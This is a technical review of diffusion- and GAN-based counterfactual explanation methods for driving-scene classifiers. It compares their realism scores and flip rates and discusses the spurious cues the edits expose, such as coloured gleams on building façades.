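The target for such a model is a whole map rather than a yes-or-no answer. Zemni and colleagues took the network's predicted map for the query image and edited it by hand, for example by adding or removing a side lane. They then searched for changes to the blobs that reduced an ordinary segmentation loss, which measures how far the network's new prediction is from the edited map, while keeping the blobs close to their original values.

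The resulting images had altered road markings and vehicles in new positions. The network treated a lane behind broken white lines as driveable, but not one behind a double yellow line, especially if the lane was also hatched. When a car stood in a driveable lane, the network could exclude the part the car occupied and still mark the rest as driveable.

These are sensible responses to relevant features, but they come from a handful of scenes, and Zemni and colleagues don't report how often the network's predictions matched the edited maps. The experiment shows that the method can target a particular patch of road, which the four action labels don't allow, but it doesn't measure how reliably the network recognizes lane markings.

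### Removing one object without a search

*OCTET* searches for an edit that flips the model's decision. An experimenter can also choose the edit in advance, usually removing an object, and measure the response. An early example, *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020), starts with video in which the car stops, masks out each tracked object in turn, reruns a driving model, and selects the object whose removal gives the highest score for "Go". Because the method tests every object the same way, its results include the objects that made no difference, which a search for flips doesn't report.

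Removing an object must also remove the traces it leaves elsewhere in the picture. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, erased single objects from real camera frames. They compared three removal tools by asking five people to rate the results out of 5. ObjectClear, which can also erase shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. They still inspected the edited frames and discarded any that showed traces of the removed object, such as red glare from the tail light of an erased car.

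The model's response must also exceed its ordinary variation, or an experimenter could mistake noise for influence. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Their planning model, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of objects instead of a camera image, and reordering the list can change its plan. They set thresholds at the 99th percentile of this reordering effect, which was 2.0 metres per second for the planned speed and 1.5 metres for the average shift in the path. An object counts as relevant only if removing it changes the plan by more than at least one of these thresholds.

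Even cleanly removing an object can fail to show that it matters. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026), a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing either one doesn't change what the waiting car does, because the other still blocks the turn, so the test would class both as irrelevant. Lusvarghi and colleagues instead start with an empty road and add one object at a time. Each approaching car then makes the waiting car stop, so both count as relevant.

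A search restricted to one blob can fail in the same way, since changing one obstacle may not flip the answer while another remains. Adding objects to an empty road has the opposite weakness. A car in the next lane may matter only when something in the driver's own lane forces a lane change, so on an otherwise empty road it would appear to have no influence.

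## How do diffusion models produce these edits, and how good are they on driving scenes?

*STEEX* and *OCTET* have to reconstruct the whole scene from codes before editing it, and lane lines or grey cars can disappear in the process. A diffusion model can instead add noise to the photograph itself and then remove it under the classifier's guidance. The results score far better on the usual measures of realism, although part of that advantage comes from copying pixels of the original.

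### Guided denoising

A single formula adds the noise:

z_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x is the query image, ε is random noise and z_t is the noisy image at step t. The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When a_t is 0.25, the query image keeps half its contrast under the noise.

The diffusion model works in the other direction. Given z_t, it predicts the average μ and the variance Σ of the slightly cleaner images that could have preceded it, and draws one of them at random. Guidance shifts the average before the draw:

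z_{t−1} = μ − Σ · ∇L + random noise with variance Σ

Subtracting the gradient ∇L of a loss L moves the picture toward lower loss. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first paper to use this procedure for counterfactuals, in a method called DiME. Its loss combines the decision loss with a penalty on visible departures from the query image and a small penalty on pixel differences. If the classifier's decision hasn't changed by the end, DiME restarts with more weight on the decision loss.

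The starting step determines how much can change. DiME uses 200 steps but starts from step 60, so the coarse layout of the photograph survives and the model redraws mainly the finer detail. According to *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), high noise levels allow large changes that are hard to confine to one place, while low noise levels keep changes local but may make them too small to alter the classifier's answer. The choice is probably harder for a street scene than for a portrait, because removing a car takes a much larger change than recolouring a lamp.

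### Why the classifier needs a clean image

A driving classifier learns from clean photographs, so its gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. Jeanneret and colleagues tested ways of guiding the edits on face portraits. When they computed the gradients directly on the noisy image, only 19.7% of the edits changed the classifier's answer, compared with 8.6% for denoising without any guidance. The rate rose to 97.9% when they gave the classifier a clean version of the current image at each step.

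Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, avoid the problem by building a classifier into the diffusion model. The resulting explanations are about the built-in classifier, so they don't help someone examine an existing driving classifier. An existing classifier needs a clean image from another source, and the main diffusion methods differ mostly in how they obtain it.

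**Repeated denoising.** At every step, DiME runs the diffusion model without guidance until it produces a clean image, then gives that image to the classifier. This takes 60 calls to the model from step 60, 59 from step 59, and so on down to 1, for a total of 1,830. Jeanneret and colleagues report about 1,800. Doubling the starting step would roughly quadruple the number of calls. An exact gradient would also have to pass back through all these calls, which takes too much memory, so DiME computes the gradient on the clean image and divides it by √a_t.

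ACE, the method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, alters the photograph's pixels directly, as an adversarial attack would. The classifier receives only a filtered copy, which ACE makes by adding a little noise and removing it with the diffusion model. The filter removes fine adversarial patterns, so the search has to find more substantial changes. The gradient passes back through the denoising, which Jeanneret and colleagues make feasible by using only 5 steps out of 100 for driving scenes.

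ACE then marks the areas of the result that differ most from the query image, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to redraw the marked areas so that they blend in. The whole procedure takes about 500 calls to the diffusion model and runs 3.6 times faster than DiME.

**One-step estimation.** The diffusion model can also predict the noise in an image. Putting that prediction into the noising formula and solving for x gives a clean estimate straight away:

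clean estimate = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · predicted noise) / √a_t

FastDiME, the method in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), replaces DiME's inner denoising runs with a single prediction of the clean image, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But when the noise is heavy, many clean images could match the same noisy one, and a single prediction tends to blur them together, so the classifier receives a poorer image.

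### MaskDiME

MaskDiME, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, combines the one-step estimate with two masks that confine the edits. It reuses existing diffusion models, so it needs no new training.

At each step, MaskDiME computes the gradient of the decision loss for every pixel of the current clean estimate, takes its size, and averages it over the three colour channels. On driving scenes, the first mask, M_z, selects the 10% of pixels with the largest values. The second, M_x, selects the top half of those. Both masks then grow slightly, so that each selected pixel becomes a block of 5 by 5. The update has two parts:

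z_{t−1} = M_z · (guided denoising of z_t) + (1 − M_z) · (query image with the noise of step t − 1)

x_{t−1} = M_x · (one-step clean estimate) + (1 − M_x) · (query image)

The first line gives the next noisy image. Inside the mask, guided denoising proceeds as in DiME. Outside it, MaskDiME replaces the model's output with the query image, plus the right amount of noise for that step. The last step adds no noise, so the final image is identical to the query image outside the final mask.

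The second line produces the clean image used to compute the classifier's next gradients. These gradients fade as the clean image approaches the target class, so the two similarity penalties begin to dominate. Guo and colleagues made the second line's mask smaller to keep more of the query image, which delays this.

They tested the components on a smile classifier for small portraits:

| Version | FID | Flip rate |
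|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
| The same with guidance 8 times as strong | 15.94 | 100% |
| With a fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| With two identical adaptive masks | 0.71 | 100% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 100% |

The one-step estimate does serious damage by itself. Stronger guidance restores the flips but causes artefacts, most of which the masks remove. Shrinking the second mask moves the classifier's output further towards the target without changing the FID.

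MaskDiME is more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. The gain over DiME roughly matches the drop in calls, from 1,830 to about 60. But Guo and colleagues measured this gain on 1,000 face portraits. For driving scenes, Jeanneret and colleagues had found that DiME gave better images when it started from step 45, which takes about 1,035 calls. If MaskDiME keeps its usual 60 steps, the gain on driving scenes would be closer to 17 times.

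### TIME and SAFE

Every method so far needs the classifier's gradients, which are unavailable if a supplier provides a driving classifier without access to its weights. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, designed TIME for this situation. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and needs only the classifier's answers:

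1. TIME learns an artificial word for the dataset as a whole, by adjusting the word's numerical code until prompts containing it help the model reproduce the training images.
2. It sorts the images by the classifier's answer and learns another artificial word for each group, for example one for "stop" and one for "forward".
3. It converts the query image into a partly noisy version using the word for the current answer, then denoises it using the word for the target answer.

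TIME is fairly quick because its third step involves no search. On portraits, it took 45 seconds per explanation, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME.

On driving scenes, TIME changes most of the picture. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the task is hard because the decision to stop or go depends on several factors at once, but they still consider the results useful for debugging. In one scene, TIME removed the red lights and added motion blur, and the classifier's prediction changed from "stop" to "forward".

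Such edits are hard to interpret because of how TIME learns its words. The word for "forward" captures whatever is common in the images that the classifier labeled "forward", including features that the classifier ignores. If those images tend to be sunny, TIME may add sunshine even if the weather has no influence on the output. When the output flips, the changes together were enough to flip it, but each visible change would need its own test.

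Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, use a GAN instead of a diffusion model. It belongs to the CycleGAN family, in which a network translates an image into another category and then back again, and training penalises any difference between the original and the image that returns. SAFE also gives the network a saliency map of the classifier's decision. An extra term in the loss penalises changes outside the salient pixels:

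saliency penalty = Σ |x − x′| · (1 − s)

Here x′ is the edited image, s is each pixel's saliency, between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all pixels. Changing a fully salient pixel adds nothing to the sum.

On BDD100K, 93.8% of SAFE's edits changed the classifier's prediction, compared with 55.1% for the GAN it builds on. The FID was almost the same, at 28.45 and 28.90. Samadi and colleagues also compare SAFE with *STEEX* and *OCTET*, but took those scores from the earlier papers. Their own classifier was a ResNet50, another standard image network, and their images were only 128 by 256 pixels, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better.

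In one scene, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues conclude from such examples that the classifier had learned to focus on relevant features. The examples only weakly support that conclusion, because SAFE's training penalises changes outside the regions marked by the saliency map. The edits would therefore concentrate on a few objects even if the classifier also responded slightly to the whole background.

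### Scores on BDD100K

Guo and colleagues collected results for a DenseNet121 that decides between moving forward and slowing down. Split-FID is the corrected version, sFID, and lower is better for both:

| Method | FID | Split-FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STEEX* | 58.8 | not reported | 99.5% |
| DiME | 7.94 | 11.40 | 90.5% |
| ACE, L1 distance | 1.02 | 6.25 | 99.9% |
| TIME | 51.5 | 76.18 | 81.8% |
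| MaskDiME | 3.19 | 7.85 | 100% |

ACE has the best realism scores, and MaskDiME is the only method that changed every one of the classifier's answers. The table omits *OCTET*, so it includes no method that can move one chosen object.

DiME may be at a disadvantage in the table because its designers tuned it for faces. Its figures come from a later run in which Jeanneret and colleagues adapted it to driving scenes and could not raise the flip rate above 90.5%. They calculate FID only on images whose answer changed, and they warn that it gives no useful comparison between methods with very different flip rates. TIME's FID of 51.5, for example, excludes the 18% of scenes where it failed to change the answer.

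A larger problem is that FID favours methods that leave most pixels untouched. A method that returned every query image unchanged would have a perfect FID of 0. ACE and MaskDiME come close to this because they paste the original back over most of the picture. *STEEX* redraws every pixel, and nearly all of its score comes from the reconstruction. Most of the gap between 58.8 and 1.02 therefore reflects how much of the photograph each method keeps, and is weak evidence of the quality of the edits.

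Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect by switching off ACE's final stage, which restores the original pixels. For a smile classifier on larger portraits, FID rose from 3.21 to 26.1.

Under split-FID, an unedited set would no longer score 0, because two random halves of a dataset always differ a little. This narrows the differences between methods. On BDD-OIA, DiME's ordinary FID is more than six times ACE's (13.70 versus 2.09), but their split-FIDs are 26.06 and 22.13. MaskDiME falls between them on both measures, with an FID of 5.43 and a split-FID of 23.38.

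Split-FID doesn't remove the advantage completely. Restoring the original pixels also improved ACE's split-FID on the portraits, from 36.8 to 20.2. If nine-tenths of an image is unchanged, it will resemble other photographs even if the edited part looks poor. Without a score for the edited area alone, ACE's lead over MaskDiME may mean only that ACE makes smaller edits. Guo and colleagues show driving scenes in which MaskDiME changes the colour of a traffic light more clearly than ACE does.

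### What a mask can hide

A mask built from the strongest gradients makes an explanation easier to read but limits which cues it can reveal. Because the gradient measures each pixel's influence separately, the mask is more likely to include a traffic light, whose strong influence is concentrated in a small area, than the tint of the sky, which may have a weak influence at each pixel but a large effect overall.

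A 512 by 256 image has 131,072 pixels, of which MaskDiME selects the top 10%, or about 13,100, before the mask grows. In such an image, cars and lane markings might cover 15,000 pixels with a gradient of 2 each, and the sky 50,000 pixels with a gradient of 1 each. If every pixel shifted by the same small amount in the favourable direction, the sky would move the classifier's output by 50,000 units and the cars and markings by 30,000. The mask would still select only pixels from the cars and markings. The edit would then show a changed car, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the sky influences the classifier.

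Two features of MaskDiME reduce this risk. It recalculates the masks at every step, so the sky could enter the mask once changes to the cars have weakened their gradients, although the classifier's answer may have flipped by then. It also expands each of the strongest pixels into a block of 25 pixels, so the mask can cover far more than a tenth of the image if the strongest pixels are scattered. The risk is greatest when a compact, relevant object and a diffuse background cue both influence the classifier, which is plausible in a street scene.

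ACE has a similar bias for a different reason. Its search can alter the whole picture, but its final stage applies a mask that keeps only the areas that changed most. A faint tint over an entire façade could fall below the threshold and disappear from the explanation. The mask might also exclude widespread changes like the motion blur that TIME added. Jeanneret and colleagues found that on driving scenes ACE mainly makes small changes, such as to red lights, which they call accurate but "too constrained" to reveal much more about what the classifier has learned.

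Rerunning the search with different random noise produces less variety when a mask is in place. On portraits, Guo and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how much five explanations of the same image differed. The average was 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE. They argue that DiME's figure overstates its useful variety because DiME often changes irrelevant parts of the background. That criticism is fair if the background doesn't influence the classifier. Discarding background changes in advance assumes this, so it is unsuitable when the aim is to find out whether the background has an influence.

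The common measures of sparsity have the same weakness. Jeanneret and colleagues compare two hypothetical methods, one that exposes every spurious correlation and one that edits only the main feature. The first gets a worse score because it changes more attributes, even though it gives the developer more information. They propose Correlation Difference instead, which checks whether attributes change together in the edits as they do in the dataset's labels. A lower score means a closer match.

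On the smile classifier for small portraits, ACE scored 1.73, DiME 2.30 and MaskDiME 2.41, where lower is better. Guo and colleagues think the local masks may explain MaskDiME's slightly higher score. But ACE also restricts its edits and scored lowest, so these results don't establish that masks hide correlated features in general. The measure also compares edits with the correlations in the dataset, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that ignores one of those correlations would score worse.

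Masks are much less of an obstacle when the spurious cue is compact. ACE's edits suggested that a smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. When Jeanneret and colleagues photographed a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, the classifier predicted "smiling", and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. A coloured gleam on one building could likewise fall inside a mask, but a change in the light over the whole street might not.

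A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the background can therefore learn more from a search restricted to background regions, such as a *STEEX* search limited to sky or buildings, than from a masked search that could edit the traffic light instead.

### Newer methods and driving scenes

CounterFlow, which Sevellec and colleagues published in October 2026, does not use a mask. They left MaskDiME out of their comparison because it confines edits to a local region, while the changes they wanted could affect the whole image. CounterFlow trains a network to move an image gradually towards the target class. The network learns from pairs of similar images that the classifier labels differently, so each new classifier needs its own training run.

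CounterFlow has two authors affiliated with the carmaker Stellantis, but its experiments include no driving scenes, only 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 32 by 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. A BDD100K image at the size used above has 128 times as many pixels as one of those photographs.

CounterFlow's edits may also change more than is needed to flip the classifier's decision. In most of the examples Sevellec and colleagues show, the decision changes early on the path, and the remaining steps make the image more typical of the target class. In a driving scene, those later steps could add features that are typical of "forward" images but played no part in changing the decision. Stopping at the first flip would reduce this but make the edits somewhat less realistic.

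FiRe, from August 2026, keeps the masks and speeds up the search. It holds the noise at one level and uses a network that predicts a clean image directly, which avoids both DiME's repeated denoising and the poor quality of the one-step estimate. It makes at most 15 updates and stops when the target class reaches a probability of 85%. Zeng and colleagues used it to generate 1,000 explanations of a smile classifier in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME.

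FiRe was tested only on faces and on chest X-rays, where the task was to remove a pacemaker from the image. It selects the pixels with the strongest gradients and then keeps only the largest connected patch, which suits those images better than street scenes. A mouth or a pacemaker usually forms one patch, but a traffic light and the brake lights of the car in front form several. Although the patch can move between updates, each new clean image shows changes only in or around the current patch. FiRe may therefore be unable to make an edit that has to alter two distant objects at once or recolour several separate buildings.

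## Which irrelevant cues have the edits exposed?

The clearest irrelevant cue is a coloured gleam on a building. Red gleams have flipped a driving classifier's answer to Stop, and green gleams have flipped it to Move Forward. Road texture and motion blur are weaker candidates. Other edits have exposed faults involving relevant objects, such as a classifier giving a green light more weight than a stopped car in the way. None of these classifiers had a deliberately introduced flaw, unlike the one that Zemni and colleagues trained with a hidden bias for a user study.

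### Gleams on buildings

Jacob and colleagues show two scenes in which *STEEX* could change only the code for buildings. Red gleams on the façades changed the classifier's prediction from Move Forward to Stop in one scene, and green gleams changed it from Stop to Move Forward in the other. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the classifier may need further investigation before it is safe to deploy.

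ACE, the diffusion method that starts from an adversarial attack, exposed the same cue. Jeanneret and colleagues note that ACE "adds traffic light colors in the buildings" to change the prediction, and it did so with both of the distance penalties they tried.

This supports the *STEEX* result. *STEEX* edited the buildings because the user allowed nothing else, but ACE could have edited any part of the picture and still edited buildings in some scenes. ACE also restores the original pixels outside the areas it edits, so reconstruction errors elsewhere in the scene can't have flipped the classifier's decision. However, ACE explained the same trained network, so its examples don't show that other driving classifiers have the same fault.

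The colours in both sets of examples are those of traffic lights. The classifier may have learned to detect red and green patches without learning that they have to come from a traffic light, although it could also have mistaken a small red patch on a wall for a distant light. The training images could have encouraged it to rely on coloured patches. In night-time footage, windows and wet surfaces can reflect a nearby signal, so the colour of the reflection would often match that of the light.

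The gleams also make the more reassuring edits harder to interpret. Turning a red traffic light green would flip a classifier that recognises traffic lights, but it would also flip one that merely compares the amounts of red and green in the picture. Editing a façade can distinguish between the two, and in the scenes shown, the result favours the simple colour comparison.

### Road texture and motion blur

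When *STEEX* could edit the whole scene, some of the edits that changed the classifier's decision from Move Forward to Stop slightly altered the texture of the road. Jacob and colleagues write that this may indicate spurious correlations. But edits in the same group also faded green traffic lights and switched on the brake lights of cars ahead, so the texture may have contributed little or nothing to the changed decisions.

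In two scenes, *STEEX* also flipped the classifier's answer by changing only the road's code, once in each direction. That code controls the lane markings as well as the surface, so these flips don't isolate the effect of texture either. A cleaner test would change the road surface and copy the original markings back onto it.

The example of motion blur comes from the scene in which TIME changed "stop" to "forward". Blur is a plausible spurious cue because it suggests that the camera's car is already moving, which is more common when the road ahead is open, but it doesn't make any action possible or impossible.

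The example can't show that the blur mattered, because TIME removed the red lights in the same edit. TIME also changes far more of the picture than ACE does. Jeanneret and colleagues report an average similarity score of 0.77 for TIME's driving edits and 0.997 for ACE's, where identical images score 1. But motion blur is easy to test without a generator, since ordinary image software can blur a photograph without changing anything else.

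### Brake lights on another vehicle

Zemni and colleagues' unexpected finding with *OCTET* comes from a single scene. The classifier did not predict Stop, although the car directly ahead seemed to be braking. When the search inserted another vehicle with lit brake lights, the prediction changed to Stop.

The result is odd if the classifier's output depends on whether the car's own path is blocked, since the output changed only when another braking car was added to the one straight ahead. It would make more sense if the output depended on the total red light in the image, which would also explain the gleams on buildings. The example doesn't establish this, because the search added a vehicle and its brake lights together. Inserting the same vehicle with its lights off would show whether the lights were necessary.

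In one *STEEX* example, the front car's brake lights changed more than those of a car to the side. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the shared code makes it weak evidence. The two findings are also compatible, because a classifier can give most weight to the car in front and still react to brake lights elsewhere.

### A green light that outweighs a stopped car

In the *STEEX* scene where a green light alone made the classifier predict Move Forward, a stopped car was still blocking the way. A driver needs both a light that permits moving forward and a clear lane.

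A classifier that adds up evidence could easily make this mistake. Suppose it gives 3 points for a green light and 2 for a clear lane, and predicts Move Forward when the total is above 2.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the fault could arise:

| Light | Lane ahead | Points | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Clear | 5 | Move Forward | Move Forward |
| Red | Clear | 2 | Stop | Stop |
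| Red | Blocked | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| Green | Blocked | 3 | Move Forward | Stop |

The classifier is wrong only when the light is green and the lane is blocked. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 4 would correct this, but training does little to raise it if such scenes are rare. They may well be rare, because a queue at a junction usually starts to move soon after the light changes.

The labels could also be responsible for the override. An annotator who sees a green light and a short queue may expect the queue to move and mark Move Forward as possible. In that case, the classifier would have learned the annotators' rule correctly, but the rule would be unsafe for a car that acts on it immediately. Jacob and colleagues discuss the override in only one scene, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

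### Three kinds of misplaced reliance

The findings fall into three groups:

- **Irrelevant background.** The classifier responds to something that doesn't affect what the car can do. The gleams on buildings belong here, as would road texture and motion blur if cleaner tests confirmed them.
- **Relevant evidence in the wrong place.** The classifier responds to the right sort of object without taking proper account of where it is. The inserted vehicle with its brake lights on may be an example, depending on whether that vehicle was in the car's way.
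- **One relevant cue overriding another.** The classifier responds to a cue that matters but lets it cancel a second cue that should have settled the answer, as when the green light outweighed the stopped car.

Only irrelevant background, such as gleams on buildings, is strictly spurious, and a classifier could ignore it without getting worse. Brake lights and traffic lights are relevant to the correct action, and a classifier that ignored brake lights or green lights would be much worse. The classifier's mistake is in how it combines these lights with position or with each other.

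The gleams don't belong under evidence in the wrong place, even though red and green matter on a traffic light. A wall never gives the driver a signal, unlike another car's brake lights, which sometimes do.

Misusing a relevant cue may be just as dangerous as relying on a spurious one. If a car stops on an open road because of a red gleam, the car behind may hit it, but a car that responds to a green light by moving off towards a stationary vehicle causes the collision itself. The second situation could arise at any junction where the queue is slow to start, whereas a misleading gleam depends on a particular building and lighting.

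These faults are also harder to notice, because a test that changed only the background would miss them. A tester can expose the override only by changing one relevant object while another still blocks the action. To expose evidence in the wrong place, the tester has to put the same object in several lanes and check whether the answer changes when it should.

### Relevant cues that the edits confirm

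The same methods show the classifier responding to much of what a driver would look at:

| Cue | What the edits did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the traffic light | A red light faded or turned green for Move Forward, and a green light faded for Stop | Jacob and colleagues |
| Brake lights of the car ahead | They faded for Move Forward and came on for Stop | Jacob and colleagues |
| Distance to the car ahead | The gap changed, which affected both the Move Forward and the Stop output | Zemni and colleagues |
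| Lane markings | A continuous line affected whether the car could go left | Zemni and colleagues |

Later methods also edit traffic lights. ACE often changes red ones, and the only driving edits that Guo and colleagues discuss for MaskDiME change the lights' colour.

Some edits towards Move Forward made the red light fade until no lamp was lit, and some edits towards Stop made a green light fade, so a dark signal accompanied opposite answers in different scenes. A classifier that weighs red against green would behave this way, since removing red favours Move Forward and removing green favours Stop. Other parts of these scenes may also have changed, so a search restricted to the traffic lights would be a better test. The difference between a dark signal and a green one matters on the road, because a failed signal doesn't give a driver permission to go.

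Some of the evidence about vehicles ahead comes from a second network, the ResNet50 that Samadi and colleagues examined. In one scene, SAFE faded out the vehicle in front, and the answer changed from Stop to Go. Samadi and colleagues infer from a motorway scene, edited to change the answer from Go to Stop, that the classifier would stop only if a leading vehicle were nearby. That goes too far, because one successful edit can show that a nearby vehicle is sufficient but not that it is necessary. TIME also changed the DenseNet's answer to "stop" by adding objects in front of the car.

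Neither Samadi and colleagues, using SAFE, nor Guo and colleagues, using MaskDiME, report an irrelevant cue in a driving scene. The classifiers they examined may still use such cues, because both methods restrict their edits in ways that can hide background cues. Guo and colleagues also applied MaskDiME to the same network for which *STEEX* and ACE had already produced the gleams.

### How often it happens

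No one has published the share of scenes in which changing only the buildings flips the classifier's answer. The high flip rates for *STEEX* and ACE come from searches that could edit the whole scene, and most of those edits may have worked by changing traffic lights or brake lights.

The published examples can't show how often editing an irrelevant cue flips a classifier's answer, because researchers choose which examples to print. Guo and colleagues, following the procedure used for ACE, made one counterfactual for each of 10,000 BDD100K validation images and 2,259 images from BDD-OIA. If building edits flipped the answer in only 1% of the BDD100K scenes, a researcher would still have about 100 examples to choose from. Zemni and colleagues describe one set of driving counterfactuals as not cherry-picked, but those start from generated images rather than photographs.

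Existing methods could provide a first estimate. ACE already produces a mask of the areas it edits, and a segmentation network could count how many of those areas lie on buildings. This would show how often an unrestricted search edits buildings, though not how often editing buildings alone is enough to change the classifier's decision.

That would require running the building-only *STEEX* search on a random sample of scenes and reporting every failure as well as every success. A useful comparison would be to recolour the same façades by a similar amount, but without guidance from the classifier. If this random recolouring also changed many of the classifier's decisions, ordinary variation between buildings could affect it on the road. The weakness would still be real if only the guided edits worked, but a car would encounter it less often.

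The small number of classifiers limits the findings even more. All the candidate background cues come from edits that explain a DenseNet121, and the gleams come from a single trained copy of it. Two networks with the same design and training data can still learn different shortcuts, so even a reliable rate for this DenseNet121 would not show how common the fault is in other driving classifiers.

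## Does a changed background reveal the classifier's fault or the generator's?

A flipped answer after an edit to the buildings does not prove that the classifier relies on buildings. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), an edited image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, or artefacts of the optimisation, and it can be hard to tell which. The same uncertainty applies to the coloured gleams that flipped a driving classifier's answer. Several kinds of error could make it seem that a façade changed the answer when something else did, and most of them are fairly simple to check for.

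### Reconstruction errors

*STEEX* and *OCTET* edit the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, and the classifier may already answer differently for the reconstruction. Zemni and colleagues measured how often *OCTET*'s reconstructions keep the classifier's original answer:

| Reconstruction | Answer kept | Changed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained only on generated images | 63.1% | 369 |
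| Encoder also trained on real images | 71.5% | 285 |
| Refined by the optimiser, without the classifier's features | 73.0% | 270 |
| Refined by the optimiser, with all terms | 91.3% | 87 |

Even with the full method, reconstruction changes the class of about 87 of every 1,000 query images before the search begins. For a yes/no output, the new answer is also the target answer, so these images can count as successful counterfactuals even if the search does nothing. If 990 of 1,000 searches succeed, up to 87 of the successes, or about 9%, may come from the reconstruction. The share for a single output would be lower if an image counts as changed when any of its four answers changes.

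The search may still add an edit to such a scene. Suppose the reconstruction loses a lane line, and the classifier now gives the target class a probability of 60%. The decision loss is 0.51, and the search might brighten a shopfront to raise the probability to 95%, which would cut the loss to 0.05. Someone comparing the result with the photograph would notice the shopfront but could easily miss the lost lane line, which had already changed the classifier's prediction.

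The loss term that preserves the classifier's features accounts for the fall from 270 to 87. It may restore small details that matter to the classifier, such as brake lights, or it may add faint patterns that make the classifier respond as it did to the photograph even though the visible detail is still missing. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

Jacob and colleagues give no comparable percentage for *STEEX*. They show reconstructions of some driving scenes, and the classifier's prediction for each is the same as for the original photograph. They also list the classifiers' probabilities for ten portraits and their reconstructions. None of those predictions changed, but one reconstruction raised the probability of "smiling" from 0.19 to 0.41, where the threshold is 0.5.

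Jacob and colleagues show the two façade scenes without their reconstructions, so readers can't check whether reconstruction alone had already changed the classifier's output. The generator's convolutional layers also mix neighbouring pixels, so an edit to a façade could alter the edge of a traffic light in front of it.

The remedy is to classify the reconstruction first and discard the scene if the prediction differs from the one for the original photograph. Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction, instead of with the photograph, then shows only what the search changed. Starting from a generated image avoids reconstruction, but the explanation then applies to a synthetic scene instead of a real photograph.

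### Features that change together

A generator learns which features tend to occur together in photographs and may then change them together. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, call such edits entangled and give the example of a classifier for blond hair. In the portraits used to train it, people with blond hair are often women and often wear heavy make-up. Some methods change hair colour and apparent gender in a single edit, so the result doesn't show which change altered the classifier's answer.

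The classifier and the generator may both have contributed. A classifier trained on these portraits could use make-up as evidence of blond hair, and an edit that changes both features would then accurately show what it uses. But the same edit would also change the prediction of a classifier that uses only hair.

In *STEEX*, a search limited to buildings can't change the code for traffic lights, which rules out the most obvious kind of entanglement. But the code for buildings controls colour, brightness and texture together. If most of the reddish façades in the training images were photographed at night, making a façade redder might also make it darker, and the classifier could be responding to the darkness.

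A mask can't separate colour from brightness because both affect the same pixels. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own earlier method, which can separate features only if they occupy different parts of the image. Their newer method, DiDAE, edits one feature at a time. A pretrained vision model converts the image into a list of numbers, z, and a dictionary supplies directions in which z can move, ideally one for each feature. An edit follows a single direction:

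z′ = z + δ · v

Here v is the chosen direction and δ is the distance moved, which the method keeps within the range found in real data. A diffusion model then generates the image corresponding to z′. When DiDAE ranks the directions by their influence on a classifier, it counts an edit only if the classifier's prediction flips and the intended feature has demonstrably changed.

One experiment used a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. An influential direction was automatically labelled "tracks". The edited images showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, which is more specific than the presence of rails, so relying on the label alone would have led to the wrong test.

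A tester could use ordinary image software, rather than a generator, to change a façade's colour while keeping its brightness fixed, and then do the reverse.

### Hidden perturbations

An edit can contain both a visible gleam and a faint pattern that causes most of the change in the classifier's output. A generator keeps out most adversarial noise, but Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that restricting the search to realistic images isn't enough. A classifier's output can also vary erratically among realistic images, and a search for the smallest edit may exploit one of these local irregularities. According to Bender and colleagues, most methods, including ACE and DiME, have no safeguard against this.

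Their own safeguard is to train a second network to imitate the classifier while responding more smoothly. Its training includes adversarial examples and blends of two images. The search follows the imitation's gradients, which should favour changes that influence the classifier consistently, and stops when the original classifier changes its answer. However, the imitation may smooth away a real but narrow dependence.

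A tester can check a single scene more directly by painting a similar gleam onto the original photograph by hand, which reproduces the visible change without the hidden pattern. Suppose the counterfactual raised the probability of Move Forward from 20% to 80%. If the painted gleam raises it to 75%, the gleam accounts for most of the effect. If the probability rises only to 25%, something else in the counterfactual probably mattered more.

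### Sparse edits without a generator

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) eliminates generator errors by editing the pixels directly instead of using a generator. This works only for classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. On an ordinary ResNet50, the method made the network highly confident in the target class without meaningfully changing the image.

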